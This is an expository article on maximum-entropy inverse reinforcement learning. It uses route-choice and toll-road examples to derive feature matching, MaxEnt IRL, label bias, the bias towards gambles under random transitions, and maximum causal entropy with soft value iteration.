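# Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the Use of KL Divergence to Stay Close to an Expert

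## What problem does inverse reinforcement learning solve?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from records of someone's behaviour. A reward function gives a numerical score for how good each situation or action is. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Roboticists use IRL to teach machines tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify, such as driving. Scientists can also use it to model what a person or an animal wants.

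Observed behaviour rarely identifies a single reward, so every IRL method needs a rule for choosing one. Maximum-entropy IRL, introduced in 2008, uses a rule from statistics. It reproduces certain averages in the data and otherwise assumes as little as possible. A 2011 variant keeps the learned behaviour as close to a reference behaviour as the data allow, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

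### The forward problem and the inverse one

A driver crossing a city makes a series of choices, which is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the intersections where the car can be), actions (the roads leading out of each intersection), transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Many versions also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

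A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory τ is one complete drive: s0, a0, s1, a1 and so on to the end. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a trajectory as a product:

p(τ) = p(s0) × π(a0 | s0) × p(s1 | s0, a0) × π(a1 | s1) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × …

The π factors are the probabilities of the driver's choices, and the other factors are the probabilities of the starting point and of where each choice takes the driver. A trajectory's return is the sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

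In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown, and we have a log of the driver's trips instead. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. The paper characterises the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. It also derives three algorithms, two for when the complete policy is known and one for the more realistic case where only some recorded trajectories are available. In every case, a large set of rewards fits the behaviour, a problem the paper calls degeneracy. To choose among these rewards, it uses a heuristic that picks one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives.

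The literature calls the person behind the log the "expert", whether or not they drive well.

Even someone who can drive well may be unable to write down a reward function for driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) note that a driver trades off following distance, keeping away from the curb and pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Both were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs. They reported that, in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the robot behaves as intended.

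### Copying the driver instead

The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which skips the reward and fits a policy to the log by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, as an early success. ALVINN's neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units, turned a 30-by-32 input image into a driving action and drove a vehicle across North America.

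Errors compound because a slightly wrong action takes the car somewhere the expert seldom went, where the training data are thin and the next action is more likely to be wrong too. This mismatch between training and use is called covariate shift. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) met a related problem when they trained a classifier to predict an outdoor robot's next step on a map. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths still matched the demonstrations poorly. Even at 85% accuracy per step, the chance of twenty correct steps in a row is about 4% if errors are independent.

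A reward also generalizes to new situations better than a list of actions does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a city driver. A clone that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection has no guidance at one the expert never visited, whereas a preference for fast roads with few stop signs still applies there. However, IRL usually has to solve a planning problem repeatedly, and it needs a model or simulator of how the world responds. Basic cloning needs neither, and researchers have found ways to reduce its main weakness, for instance by asking the expert to label the states that the learner reaches.

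### Features, and the case for matching them

A separate reward for every state and action would be far too many unknowns for a short log. The standard simplification makes the reward a weighted sum of a few features:

r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) = θ1 f1(s, a) + … + θk fk(s, a)

The designer supplies the features f, and the observer has to find the weights θ. The vector f(τ) contains the discounted total of each feature along a trajectory τ, so the return is θ · f(τ). A policy's feature expectation is the average of f(τ) over the trajectories it produces.

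Suppose the driver has three routes, the features are minutes of driving and number of traffic lights, and discounting is negligible.

| Route | Minutes | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 | 8 |
| Avenue | 20 | 4 |
| Ring road | 30 | 0 |

A driver who always takes the avenue has the feature expectation (20, 4).

Abbeel and Ng saw that a learner can do as well as the expert without ever finding θ. Let a policy π have the same feature expectation as the expert E. Then, for every θ:

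E_π[return] = E_π[θ · f(τ)] = θ · E_π[f(τ)]

= θ · E_E[f(τ)] = E_E[θ · f(τ)] = E_E[return]

The first line holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The second line substitutes one feature expectation for the other. The argument holds even if the expert is not optimal. If the two feature expectations differ by a vector of length ε, and θ has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε.

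The argument assumes that the reward is linear in the features. If the driver also likes to pass a certain bakery, and no feature records bakeries, a policy can match minutes and lights exactly and still serve the driver badly. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall in reward grows at most in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

In each round, their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a margin above ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies then has a feature expectation within ε of the expert's.

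In a test on a 128-by-128 grid, an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions. The grid was divided into 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. The test favored the algorithm because the true reward was exactly linear in the features supplied and the algorithm had an exact solver for the MDP.

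The second test was a driving simulator with 15 features, five for lane position and ten for the distance to the nearest car. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style, as judged by eye. In the careful style, the human driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane and the learned policy spent 60.4%. The weights also looked sensible, with collisions at −0.08 for the careful style and +0.23 for the one that aimed at other cars. But Abbeel and Ng noted that their theory guarantees only the learned policy's performance and nothing about the weights.

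Two minutes of driving is also far less data than their theorem guarantees is enough. The theorem shows that (2k / (ε(1−γ))²) × log(2k/δ) demonstrations are sufficient, where k is the number of features, ε the acceptable error in returns and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, a 5% chance of failure and an error of 1 in returns that can reach 10, this is about 19,000 trajectories. The bound covers the worst case, and the simulator was evidently far from that case.

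### What matching leaves open

If every reward weight is zero, all policies earn zero return, so all of them are optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward therefore fits any log of behavior, which Ratliff and colleagues cite as the standard reason for calling IRL ill-posed.

Even after the zero reward is ruled out, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Consider a driver who always takes the route through the centre. The ring road takes 20 minutes longer and has 8 fewer lights, and the avenue takes 10 minutes longer and has 4 fewer. The centre is therefore the best route for anyone who would rather stop at a light than drive for an extra two and a half minutes. The log would be the same whether the driver considered a light as bad as zero, one or two extra minutes of driving. Multiplying all the reward weights by ten would also leave the best route unchanged.

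That multiplication never changes which route is best, but the uncertainty about the lights can matter when the driver has to choose a route in a second city. There, one route takes ten minutes and has three lights, and the other takes thirteen minutes and has none. Someone indifferent to lights takes the shorter route, while someone who counts each light as two extra minutes takes the longer one, because the shorter now feels like sixteen minutes. Gleave and Toyer likewise distinguish differences in reward that never change the optimal policy from those that change it only in states missing from the demonstrations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so the problem is not a lack of data.

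Matching the expert's feature averages also doesn't ensure matching behaviour. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to choose between the centre and the ring road averages 20 minutes and 4 lights, the same as the driver who takes the avenue every day. By the two-line argument, their expected returns are equal under every θ, but they never take the same route. The mixtures in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also pick a policy at random at the start of each trajectory, so a learner can have the algorithm's full performance guarantee and still behave nothing like the expert.

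### Choosing by the widest margin

Maximum-margin planning, the method of Ratliff and colleagues, turns Ng and Russell's heuristic into a well-defined optimisation. In slightly simplified form:

minimise ½‖θ‖² + Cζ

subject to θ · f(E) + ζ ≥ θ · f(π) + L(π) for every policy π

Here f(E) and f(π) are feature expectations, and L(π) is a loss that grows with the difference between π and the demonstrations, for example the number of places π visits that the expert did not. The more a policy differs from the demonstrations, the larger the margin by which the expert's reward must exceed its reward. The slack ζ allows violations of these constraints, with a penalty weighted by C. The zero reward now incurs this penalty because it gives the expert no margin over any policy and so requires slack.

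The method generalised well from very little data when the demonstrations were clean. Trained on one example path along a road in a satellite image, the planner kept to roads in a different part of the map, and when trained on one path through woodland, it kept to the trees.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues argued in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that maximum-margin planning runs into difficulty when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, as often happens with imperfect demonstrators. Gammelli and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that slack lets maximum-margin planning learn something useful from a suboptimal expert, whereas Abbeel and Ng's version may return zero weights.

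The three routes show how both can be right. Let the loss on each route be the share of days on which the driver avoided it. Gammelli and colleagues have in mind a driver who takes the centre nine days in ten and the ring road on the tenth. Slack allows for the tenth day, and the weights favour the centre.

For the driver who always chooses the avenue, the optimal solution is θ = 0, the empty reward that the margin was there to exclude. The avenue lies exactly halfway between the other two routes on both features, so any θ that scores it above the centre scores it below the ring road by the same amount. Favouring either of those routes increases the slack, and nonzero weights that score all three equally only add to ‖θ‖². The coin-tosser's behaviour gives the same result. Slack can help when a demonstration is mostly consistent with some reward, but not when the behaviour lies between the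 extremes.

Part of the difficulty is that a margin method requires the expert's behavior to score higher than the alternatives. A probability distribution over routes can instead represent a driver who sometimes takes one route and sometimes another, but we then have to choose which distribution to use.

### Entropy, KL divergence and Jaynes's principle

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution P is:

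H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

With natural logarithms, the driver who always takes the avenue has entropy 0, and the coin-tosser has entropy log 2, about 0.69. A driver who picks each of the three routes a third of the time has entropy log 3, about 1.10, which is the maximum for three routes.

KL divergence, or relative entropy, compares P with a second distribution R:

KL(P∥R) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/R(x))

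The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that, across the city, a quarter of drivers take the centre, half the avenue and a quarter the ring road, and call this distribution R. Let P be the distribution for one driver who splits evenly between the centre and the avenue. Then KL(P∥R) = ½ log 2 + ½ log 1, about 0.35. KL(R∥P) is infinite, because the ring road has a probability of a quarter under R and zero under P. Since the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When R is uniform over n options, KL(P∥R) equals log n − H(P), so maximising the entropy of P is the same as keeping P as close as possible to uniform.

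The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957 that, of all the distributions consistent with what one knows, one should adopt the one with the highest entropy. Suppose an observer knows only that a driver averages 20 minutes and 4 lights. Every distribution with those averages gives the centre and the ring road the same probability p, and the avenue the remaining 1 − 2p. Entropy is highest at p = 1/3, so an observer following Jaynes's principle assigns each route a probability of 1/3.

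Gleave and Toyer mention one defence of this choice that treats prediction as a game. A forecaster assigns probabilities to the routes, and their loss is −log of the probability they gave to the route the driver takes. An adversary can pick any driver who matches the known averages. Forecasting the avenue with certainty leads to an infinite loss if the adversary picks the coin-tosser. Giving each route a probability of one third leads to a loss of 1.10 whichever driver the adversary picks, and every other forecast has a higher worst-case loss.

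The usefulness of the guarantee depends on what the observer counts as known. If the driver takes the avenue every day in the log, assigning each route a probability of one third describes this driver badly, but the two averages don't capture this pattern. Adding a third feature that counts trips by the avenue would fix that, since its average of 1 is possible only if the avenue has probability 1.

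## How does maximum entropy choose among explanations?

Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's principle to whole trajectories. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce an expert's feature averages, but most of them also make some trajectories more likely than others for reasons unrelated to the features. Their 2008 method, MaxEnt IRL, picks the distribution with the highest entropy, which makes some trajectories more likely than others only as far as matching the averages requires. The same calculation gives the reward weights.

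The derivation is simplest in a deterministic environment, where each action leads to one known next state. A driver's choices then determine the whole trajectory, so a distribution over trajectories describes only the driver's behavior.

### From averages to an exponential formula

Let f̃ be the average of f(τ) over the expert's recorded trajectories. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

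subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

where the sums run over all possible trajectories. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrangian, which adds each constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number called its multiplier. With one multiplier θi for each feature and a multiplier λ for the total probability, the Lagrangian is

J = −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) + θ · (Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1)

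At the maximum, a tiny change in the probability of any one trajectory leaves J unchanged:

∂J/∂P(τ) = −log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0

So P(τ) equals exp(θ · f(τ)) times exp(λ − 1), and the second factor is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must add up to one, that factor has to be one over the sum of all the exponentials:

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ))

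Z(θ) is the partition function. Entropy is strictly concave, so this distribution is the only maximum.

The exponent θ · f(τ) has the same form as the return of a trajectory when the reward is a weighted sum of features, so the multipliers act as reward weights. Here the linear form of the reward follows from the decision to match feature averages, as Osa and colleagues note, whereas Abbeel and Ng had to assume it. Trajectories with equal returns have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of return makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as likely.

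Mathematically, θ measures how fast the highest attainable entropy falls as the required averages rise. Interpreting θ as what the driver wants requires a separate argument about how people choose, because nothing in the derivation implies that the driver is pursuing a reward.

The formula deals with the zero reward, which fits any behaviour if the expert only has to be optimal. In MaxEnt IRL, zero weights predict specifically that all trajectories are equally likely. They are the correct weights for the driver in the previous section who averages 20 minutes and 4 lights over the three routes, because equal probabilities produce those averages.

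The formulas Gammelli and colleagues give, like those in the 2008 paper, produce a distribution over trajectories and a single vector of weights, though they describe the method as finding a distribution over reward functions. Bayesian IRL does keep a distribution over rewards, starting from a prior and updating it on the demonstrations.

### Three routes and their tolls

Suppose three routes cross zero, one and two toll roads, the number of toll roads is the only feature, and the expert averages 1.2. Many distributions have that average:

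| Distribution | No tolls | One toll | Two tolls | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never takes the toll-free route | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Never takes the one-toll route | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 1.07 |

To find the last row, write x for exp(θ). The three routes then have weights 1, x and x², and the average number of tolls must be 1.2:

(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.2

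This simplifies to 4x² − x − 6 = 0, whose positive root is x ≈ 1.356, so θ ≈ 0.305. The partition function is 1 + 1.356 + 1.839 ≈ 4.195. Dividing each weight by it gives the probabilities 0.238, 0.323 and 0.438.

The weight on the toll count may be positive because toll roads are faster and the model has no feature for time, rather than because the driver enjoys paying.

If the driver had to be optimal, any positive weight would send them down the two-toll route every day and any negative weight down the toll-free one. Only the zero reward would allow an average of 1.2. MaxEnt IRL instead treats the average as a sign of a mild preference. It also fixes the scale of the reward, which optimal behaviour does not determine, because a larger weight makes the driver's choices more consistent. Multiplying θ by ten would raise the probability of the two-toll route to 0.95 and the average to 1.95,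 which contradicts the data.

However, if the expert takes the two-toll route every time, the average number of tolls is 2, and no finite θ reproduces it. The fit keeps improving as θ grows.

The maximum-entropy distribution is always unique, but more than one set of weights may produce it. On each of the three routes from the previous section, twice the minutes plus five times the lights equals 60. Adding 2 to the weight on minutes and 5 to the weight on lights therefore raises every return by 60 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. We can't infer from the weights how much the driver minds a red light, even though the probabilities of those routes are determined.

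### Fitting the weights to a log

With many features there is no quadratic to solve, and the usual approach is maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood of the log is

L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ)

and differentiating it gives

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ)

This gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the model's. It is zero exactly when the two match, so maximum likelihood and maximum entropy have the same solution. The weight on tolls goes up when the model crosses fewer toll roads than the expert and down when it crosses more.

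In the toll example, the model averages 1 toll at θ = 0, and the gradient is 0.2. Repeatedly adding the gradient to θ gives 0.20, 0.27, 0.29 and 0.30, which approach 0.305. L is concave in a deterministic environment, so the search can't get stuck at a lower local maximum. At the maximum, L equals minus the entropy of the fitted distribution, here −1.07.

L depends on the data only through f̃. Suppose one log of ten trips has two with no tolls, four with one and four with two, while another has none with no tolls, eight with one and two with two. Both average 1.2 tolls per trip, so both lead to the same θ and the same forecast for ten trips, about 2.4 with no tolls, 3.2 with one and 4.4 with two. This forecast is close to the first log and far from the second.

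Ten trips are also weak evidence about the average itself. Under the fitted model, the average of ten trips has a standard error of about 0.25, which is more than the gap of 0.2 between this driver and one with no preference. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that requiring the model to match each average only to within some tolerance is equivalent to maximizing the same likelihood with a penalty proportional to the size of each weight. In the toll example, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers θ from 0.305 to about 0.15, and a tolerance of 0.2 lowers it to zero. The penalty also keeps the weight finite for the perfectly consistent driver, at about 2.4 with a tolerance of 0.1.

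By a standard statistical argument, the error bound on the averages grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The 2008 paper contrasts this with margin methods and models that normalise at each state, which rely on techniques that scale linearly.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) maximises the same likelihood with the same gradient. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the likelihood for a reward R(τ) that need not be linear. The gradient is then the difference between the average of ∇R(τ) under the expert and its average under the model. When R(τ) = θ · f(τ), this is the difference in average feature counts. With a nonlinear reward, L need not be concave.

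### Two passes instead of a list of paths

The gradient requires an average over all trajectories, and there are soon too many to list. Twenty successive junctions with two exits each give over a million paths, and Ziebart and colleagues wanted to model taxi drivers on a network of more than 300,000 road segments.

The algorithm avoids listing every path by calculating the expected number of visits to each state under the model. It resembles the forward–backward algorithm used for sequence models. To see how it works in the toll example, suppose a driver can take either a free road straight from the start to the destination or a toll bridge to a junction. From the junction, a free street and a toll tunnel both lead to the destination.

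The backward pass starts at the end of the journey:

1. Set Z = 1 at the destination.
2. For each road out of a state, multiply exp(reward of the road) by Z at the far end. Add up the results to get Z for the state, and repeat for N rounds. At the junction, the street contributes 1 and the tunnel 1.356, so Z = 2.356. At the start, the free road contributes 1 and the bridge 1.356 × 2.356 = 3.195, so Z = 4.195. This is the partition function from before, found without listing a single complete route.
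3. Divide each road's contribution by the Z of its state to get the probability of taking it. The bridge gets 3.195/4.195 = 0.762, and the tunnel, once the driver is at the junction, gets 1.356/2.356 = 0.576.

The forward pass then follows the traffic:

4. Put a probability of 1 on the start.
5. At each time step, send the probability at every state down its roads in the proportions found in step 3. The junction receives 0.762, of which 0.438 goes through the tunnel and 0.323 along the street.
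6. Add up the visits over all time steps.

The model pays at the bridge with probability 0.762 and at the tunnel with probability 0.438. It therefore pays 1.2 tolls on average, which matches the expert's average, so the gradient is zero. At any other θ, the difference between the model's average and 1.2 would give the direction in which to change θ. The computation in each round grows with the number of roads, not the number of paths. For the twenty junctions, the backward pass adds up forty terms.

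The original paper attaches rewards to states instead of roads, which makes no difference here. To handle random transitions, it also multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probabilities of its transitions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that this approximation yields an "optimistic" policy, chosen as if the agent had some control over chance.

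A road network has loops, so some trips could go on forever, and Z may be infinite even if every road has a negative reward. If every junction offers two ways to keep driving, the number of paths doubles with each extra road, and Z is finite only if each road has a reward below −log 2, about −0.69. A limit on trip length or a discount factor removes the problem. Ziebart and colleagues state that even without either, the entropy-maximising weights give a finite Z, provided that every demonstrated trip reached its destination in a finite number of steps.

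### Where the published algorithm is only approximate

Ziebart and colleagues (2008) wrote that their algorithm approximates an infinite horizon with a large fixed one. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) found that the published algorithms only approximate the marginals needed for learning. These are the probabilities that the model visits each state or takes each action, and the gradient depends on them.

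The error can arise, for example, when a driver can circle the block before leaving for a destination. At each step, the driver either leaves or makes one circuit and comes back. Neither choice brings a reward or penalty, and a trip can take at most three steps. The driver can make zero, one or two circuits, so each possible trip should have a probability of 1/3, and the average should be one circuit.

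After three rounds of the backward pass, Z at the start is 3, and trips that begin with a circuit account for 2 of the 3. Step 3 therefore sets the probability of a circuit to 2/3, which is correct for the driver's first decision. The probability should then fall to 1/2, because there is time for only one more circuit, and finally to 0. But step 3 produces a single probability for each state, so the forward pass uses 2/3 every time and gives an average of 1.41 circuits instead of 1. Osa and colleagues set Z = 1 only at the destination in their restatement of the algorithm. The original sets Z = 1 at every state, so it also counts trips in which the driver is still circling when time runs out, and its result is slightly worse.

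On the toll roads, where there are no loops and no chance events, both versions are exact.

An exact calculation has to keep separate totals for each time step. Let α_t(s) be the summed weight of all partial trips that reach state s at step t, and β_t(s) the summed weight of all ways to finish from there in the time remaining. The probability that a trip passes through s at step t is then

α_t(s) × β_t(s) / Z

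For the driver going round the block, this kind of calculation gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for a circuit at the first, second and third steps. These add up to one circuit, as they should.

Snoswell and colleagues built an exact algorithm of this forward–backward type that accepts demonstrations of different lengths. The basic version's running time grows with the square of the longest demonstration's length. A faster version pads the shorter demonstrations to the same length so that one sweep can cover them all, and its running time grows only linearly with the longest demonstration's length.

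In experiments, the exact algorithm learned rewards better than the approximate ones. It also scaled to a large real-world dataset for forecasting drivers' behaviour.

The approximate algorithm's forward pass still correctly computes where a driver with those fixed probabilities would go over N steps. If the fitting ends with these counts equal to the expert's, the learned policy has the expert's feature averages, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about returns applies to it. However, the policy may not have maximum entropy, and the weights may not be the most likely ones. This may not matter if the goal is only a policy that performs well, but anyone who wants to interpret the weights should use exact inference.

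### Label bias

Several Bayesian and hybrid IRL methods from 2007 instead model each decision separately. They make the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on a sketch with three paths from A to B, all with the same reward. Path 3 leaves A on its own, while paths 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then divide. The trajectory model gives each path a probability of 1/3. The action-based model gives each road out of A 50%, because both lead to equally good journeys. The 50% on the shared stretch then splits evenly, so paths 1 and 2 get 25% each and path 3 gets 50%. These probabilities can change on the way back from B to A, even though the paths are the same. If all three roads meet at B, the action-based model gives each of them 1/3.

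This effect is called label bias, a term from research on conditional random fields, which are models for labelling sequences such as the words in a sentence. Probability is divided separately among the alternatives at each junction, so a path through many junctions receives less of it than a path through few.

Label bias can even reverse the order of preference. Suppose paths 1 and 2 each earn half a unit more reward than path 3. The action-based model sends 62% of drivers down the shared stretch, where they split evenly between paths 1 and 2. Each of those paths gets 31%, while path 3 gets 38%, so the worst path is the most probable. The trajectory model gives 38% to each of paths 1 and 2 and 23% to path 3.

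Like the action-based models, the trajectory model assigns probabilities at each junction (step 3 of the algorithm), but it normalises Z rather than a quantity based on Q*. Q* includes only the best continuation beyond a road, whereas Z sums over all of them, so a road that leads to two good paths gets twice the weight of a road that leads to one. Ziebart and colleagues add that the action-based models can be harder to fit, because their optimisation problems may have several local minima. In their test on taxi routes, the trajectory model predicted somewhat better.

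### Should similar paths count separately?

Giving equally good paths equal probability makes sense if the paths are really different options, but it makes less sense if paths 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small park they pass. Economists and psychologists call this the duplicates problem. Adding a copy of an option to the menu should hardly change how often people choose the other options, but in an exponential model it does.

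Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested how adding similar options affects people's choices, using data from 77 online participants. Participants chose a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of those who chose a good path went left. Another group saw two extra paths on the right, similar to the original one and just as short. The exponential model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did.

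Their own model divides the weight of each trajectory by the density of similar trajectories around it:

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ′, and s(τ, τ′) is high when two trajectories have similar features. Trajectories with identical features then share the probability of a single option. This model predicted 47.5% for the left path, which was closer to the 41% observed. Only 37 people took part in the trial with the extra paths, so the data clearly count against the exponential model's 23% but can't say exactly how much similar paths should share. In simulations where the true reward was known, Bobu and colleagues also found that their model inferred the reward more accurately.

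If paths 1 and 2 in Ziebart's sketch were near-copies, a model that groups similar trajectories would predict roughly 25% for each of them and 50% for path 3, the same numbers that label bias produces. The action-based model gives these numbers because of where the junctions are, and it would give them even if paths 1 and 2 went through different towns. The trajectory model makes the opposite mistake, treating the two paths as separate even when they are alike. Maximising entropy means staying as close as possible to equal probability for every trajectory, so the prediction depends on what the modeller has counted as a separate trajectory.

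## What changes when outcomes are random?

In a deterministic environment, a trajectory reflects only the driver's choices, but when outcomes are random, it also reflects chance. For example, a driver can choose to try a mountain pass but can't control whether it is open.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues dealt with chance by imagining a list o that fixes in advance where every action will lead. Given the list, the environment is deterministic and the exponential formula applies, with a partition function Z(θ, o) for that list. Averaging over the lists gives

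P(τ) = Σ p(o) × exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ, o)

where the sum runs over the lists that make τ possible. This is usually too much to compute, so they assumed that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same for every list. That leaves

P(τ) ≈ exp(θ · f(τ)) × p(s1 | s0, a0) × p(s2 | s1, a1) × … / Z(θ)

which is the deterministic formula with the transition probabilities multiplied in. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later derived the same formula exactly, by minimising a KL divergence, but its predictions stay the same.

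### Why the 2008 formula favours gambles

Suppose the main road always earns the driver a reward of 1. The pass earns 3 if it is open and −3 if it is closed. Both are equally likely, and the driver finds out which only on arrival. The pass earns 0 on average, so it is the worse choice.

| Trip | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | exp(1) = 2.72 | 0.213 |
| Pass, open | ½ exp(3) = 10.04 | 0.785 |
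| Pass, closed | ½ exp(−3) = 0.02 | 0.002 |

Under the formula, the driver goes over the pass 79% of the time. The formula also assigns an open pass about 400 times the probability of a closed one, although the true odds are even and no policy can change them.

The logarithm of the weight of an open pass is 3 − log 2, or 2.31. The modelled driver behaves as if he could guarantee an open pass by giving up log 2, about 0.69, of its reward, which would still leave him with more than the main road's reward of 1. Gleave and Toyer explain the problem in terms of this reduction in reward. The possibility of a closed pass hardly affects the choice, because its weight is already close to zero. If a closed pass carried a penalty of 100 instead of 3, the probability of taking the pass would still be 79%.

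In general, the formula sets a gamble's value to the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), which is never less than the average reward. For small stakes, the excess is about half the variance. If the pass gave a reward of +0.3 or −0.3, the excess would be only 0.04, so assuming that randomness has a limited effect would do little harm. With rewards of +3 or −3, the excess would be 2.31.

The assumption of a constant partition function also fails here, since Z is 22.8 when the pass is open and 2.8 when it is closed. But dropping the assumption doesn't solve the problem, because the exact average over lists would describe a driver who knew whether the pass was open before setting out. It gives the pass a probability of 45%, the average of 88% on days when it is open and 2% on days when it is closed.

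The bias also distorts what an observer infers. For example, a driver who chooses the pass on 27% of trips earns 0.73 on average. If the reward itself is the only feature, with weight θ, an exact fit of the 2008 formula to a long log of these trips gives θ ≈ 0.05. The fitted formula predicts that the driver chooses the pass on 49% of trips, and it matches the average of 0.73 partly by giving the pass a 58% chance of being open.

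The published 2008 algorithm can't fit this driver. Its forward pass uses the true odds, so it can't improve the fit by changing them, and for every value of θ it predicts that the driver takes the pass on at least 48.6% of trips. The model's average reward therefore never exceeds 0.51. The gradient stays positive, so θ keeps growing and the modelled driver gambles more and more.

### Counting only the randomness in the choices

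One possible repair is to hold the odds fixed and choose only the policy, still maximising the entropy of the trajectories. This rules out the impossible odds, but the policy is still biased towards gambles. Gleave and Toyer show that, for a known starting point, the entropy of the trajectories is the entropy of the transitions plus the entropy of the choices. If we know nothing else about the driver, maximising this sum means the driver takes the pass two-thirds of the time, because the pass has two outcomes and the main road has one. Maximising only the entropy of the choices reduces this to half the time.

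Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, therefore maximise the entropy of the choices alone. This is the causal entropy:

H(A∥S) = E[−Σ log π(a_t | s_0, …, s_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1})]

The sum runs over time steps t, and each action depends only on what the driver has seen and done so far. Information theorists had already used this quantity to study communication channels with feedback.

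Ordinary conditional entropy, H(A | S), instead conditions each action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones. Here the later states, such as being at a closed pass, show which road the driver took, so the conditional entropy is zero, while the causal entropy is 0.58 for a driver who takes the pass 27% of the time.

Maximum causal entropy (MCE) IRL solves this problem:

maximise E_π[−Σ log π_t(a_t | s_t)]

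subject to E_π[f(τ)] = f̃ and Σ_a π_t(a | s) = 1 for every s and t

given the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a)

The policy needs only the current state and the time, because the transitions are Markov and the features add up step by step. With discounting, the causal entropy term at step t has weight γ^t. For settings that never end, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the long-run average per step instead.

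### From causal entropy to soft value iteration

As in the deterministic case, we add the feature constraint to the objective with multipliers θ. For a given θ, the policy then has to maximise

E_π[Σ (θ · f(s_t, a_t) − log π_t(a_t | s_t))]

which is the expected reward plus the causal entropy. We can solve this backwards from the last decision, leaving out discounting for simplicity.

In the last state s, write Q(a) for θ · f(s, a). The driver's action probabilities must maximise Σ π(a)(Q(a) − log π(a)) and add up to one. With a multiplier μ for the total, setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

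Q(a) − log π(a) − 1 + μ = 0

so π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)). Writing V for log Σ exp(Q(a)), we get π(a) = exp(Q(a) − V). Then Q(a) − log π(a) equals V for every action, and V is the highest value the driver can reach from this state.

One step earlier, an action brings its immediate reward plus the average V of the states it may lead to. The driver faces the same problem with a new Q, and so on back to the start:

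Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = log Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

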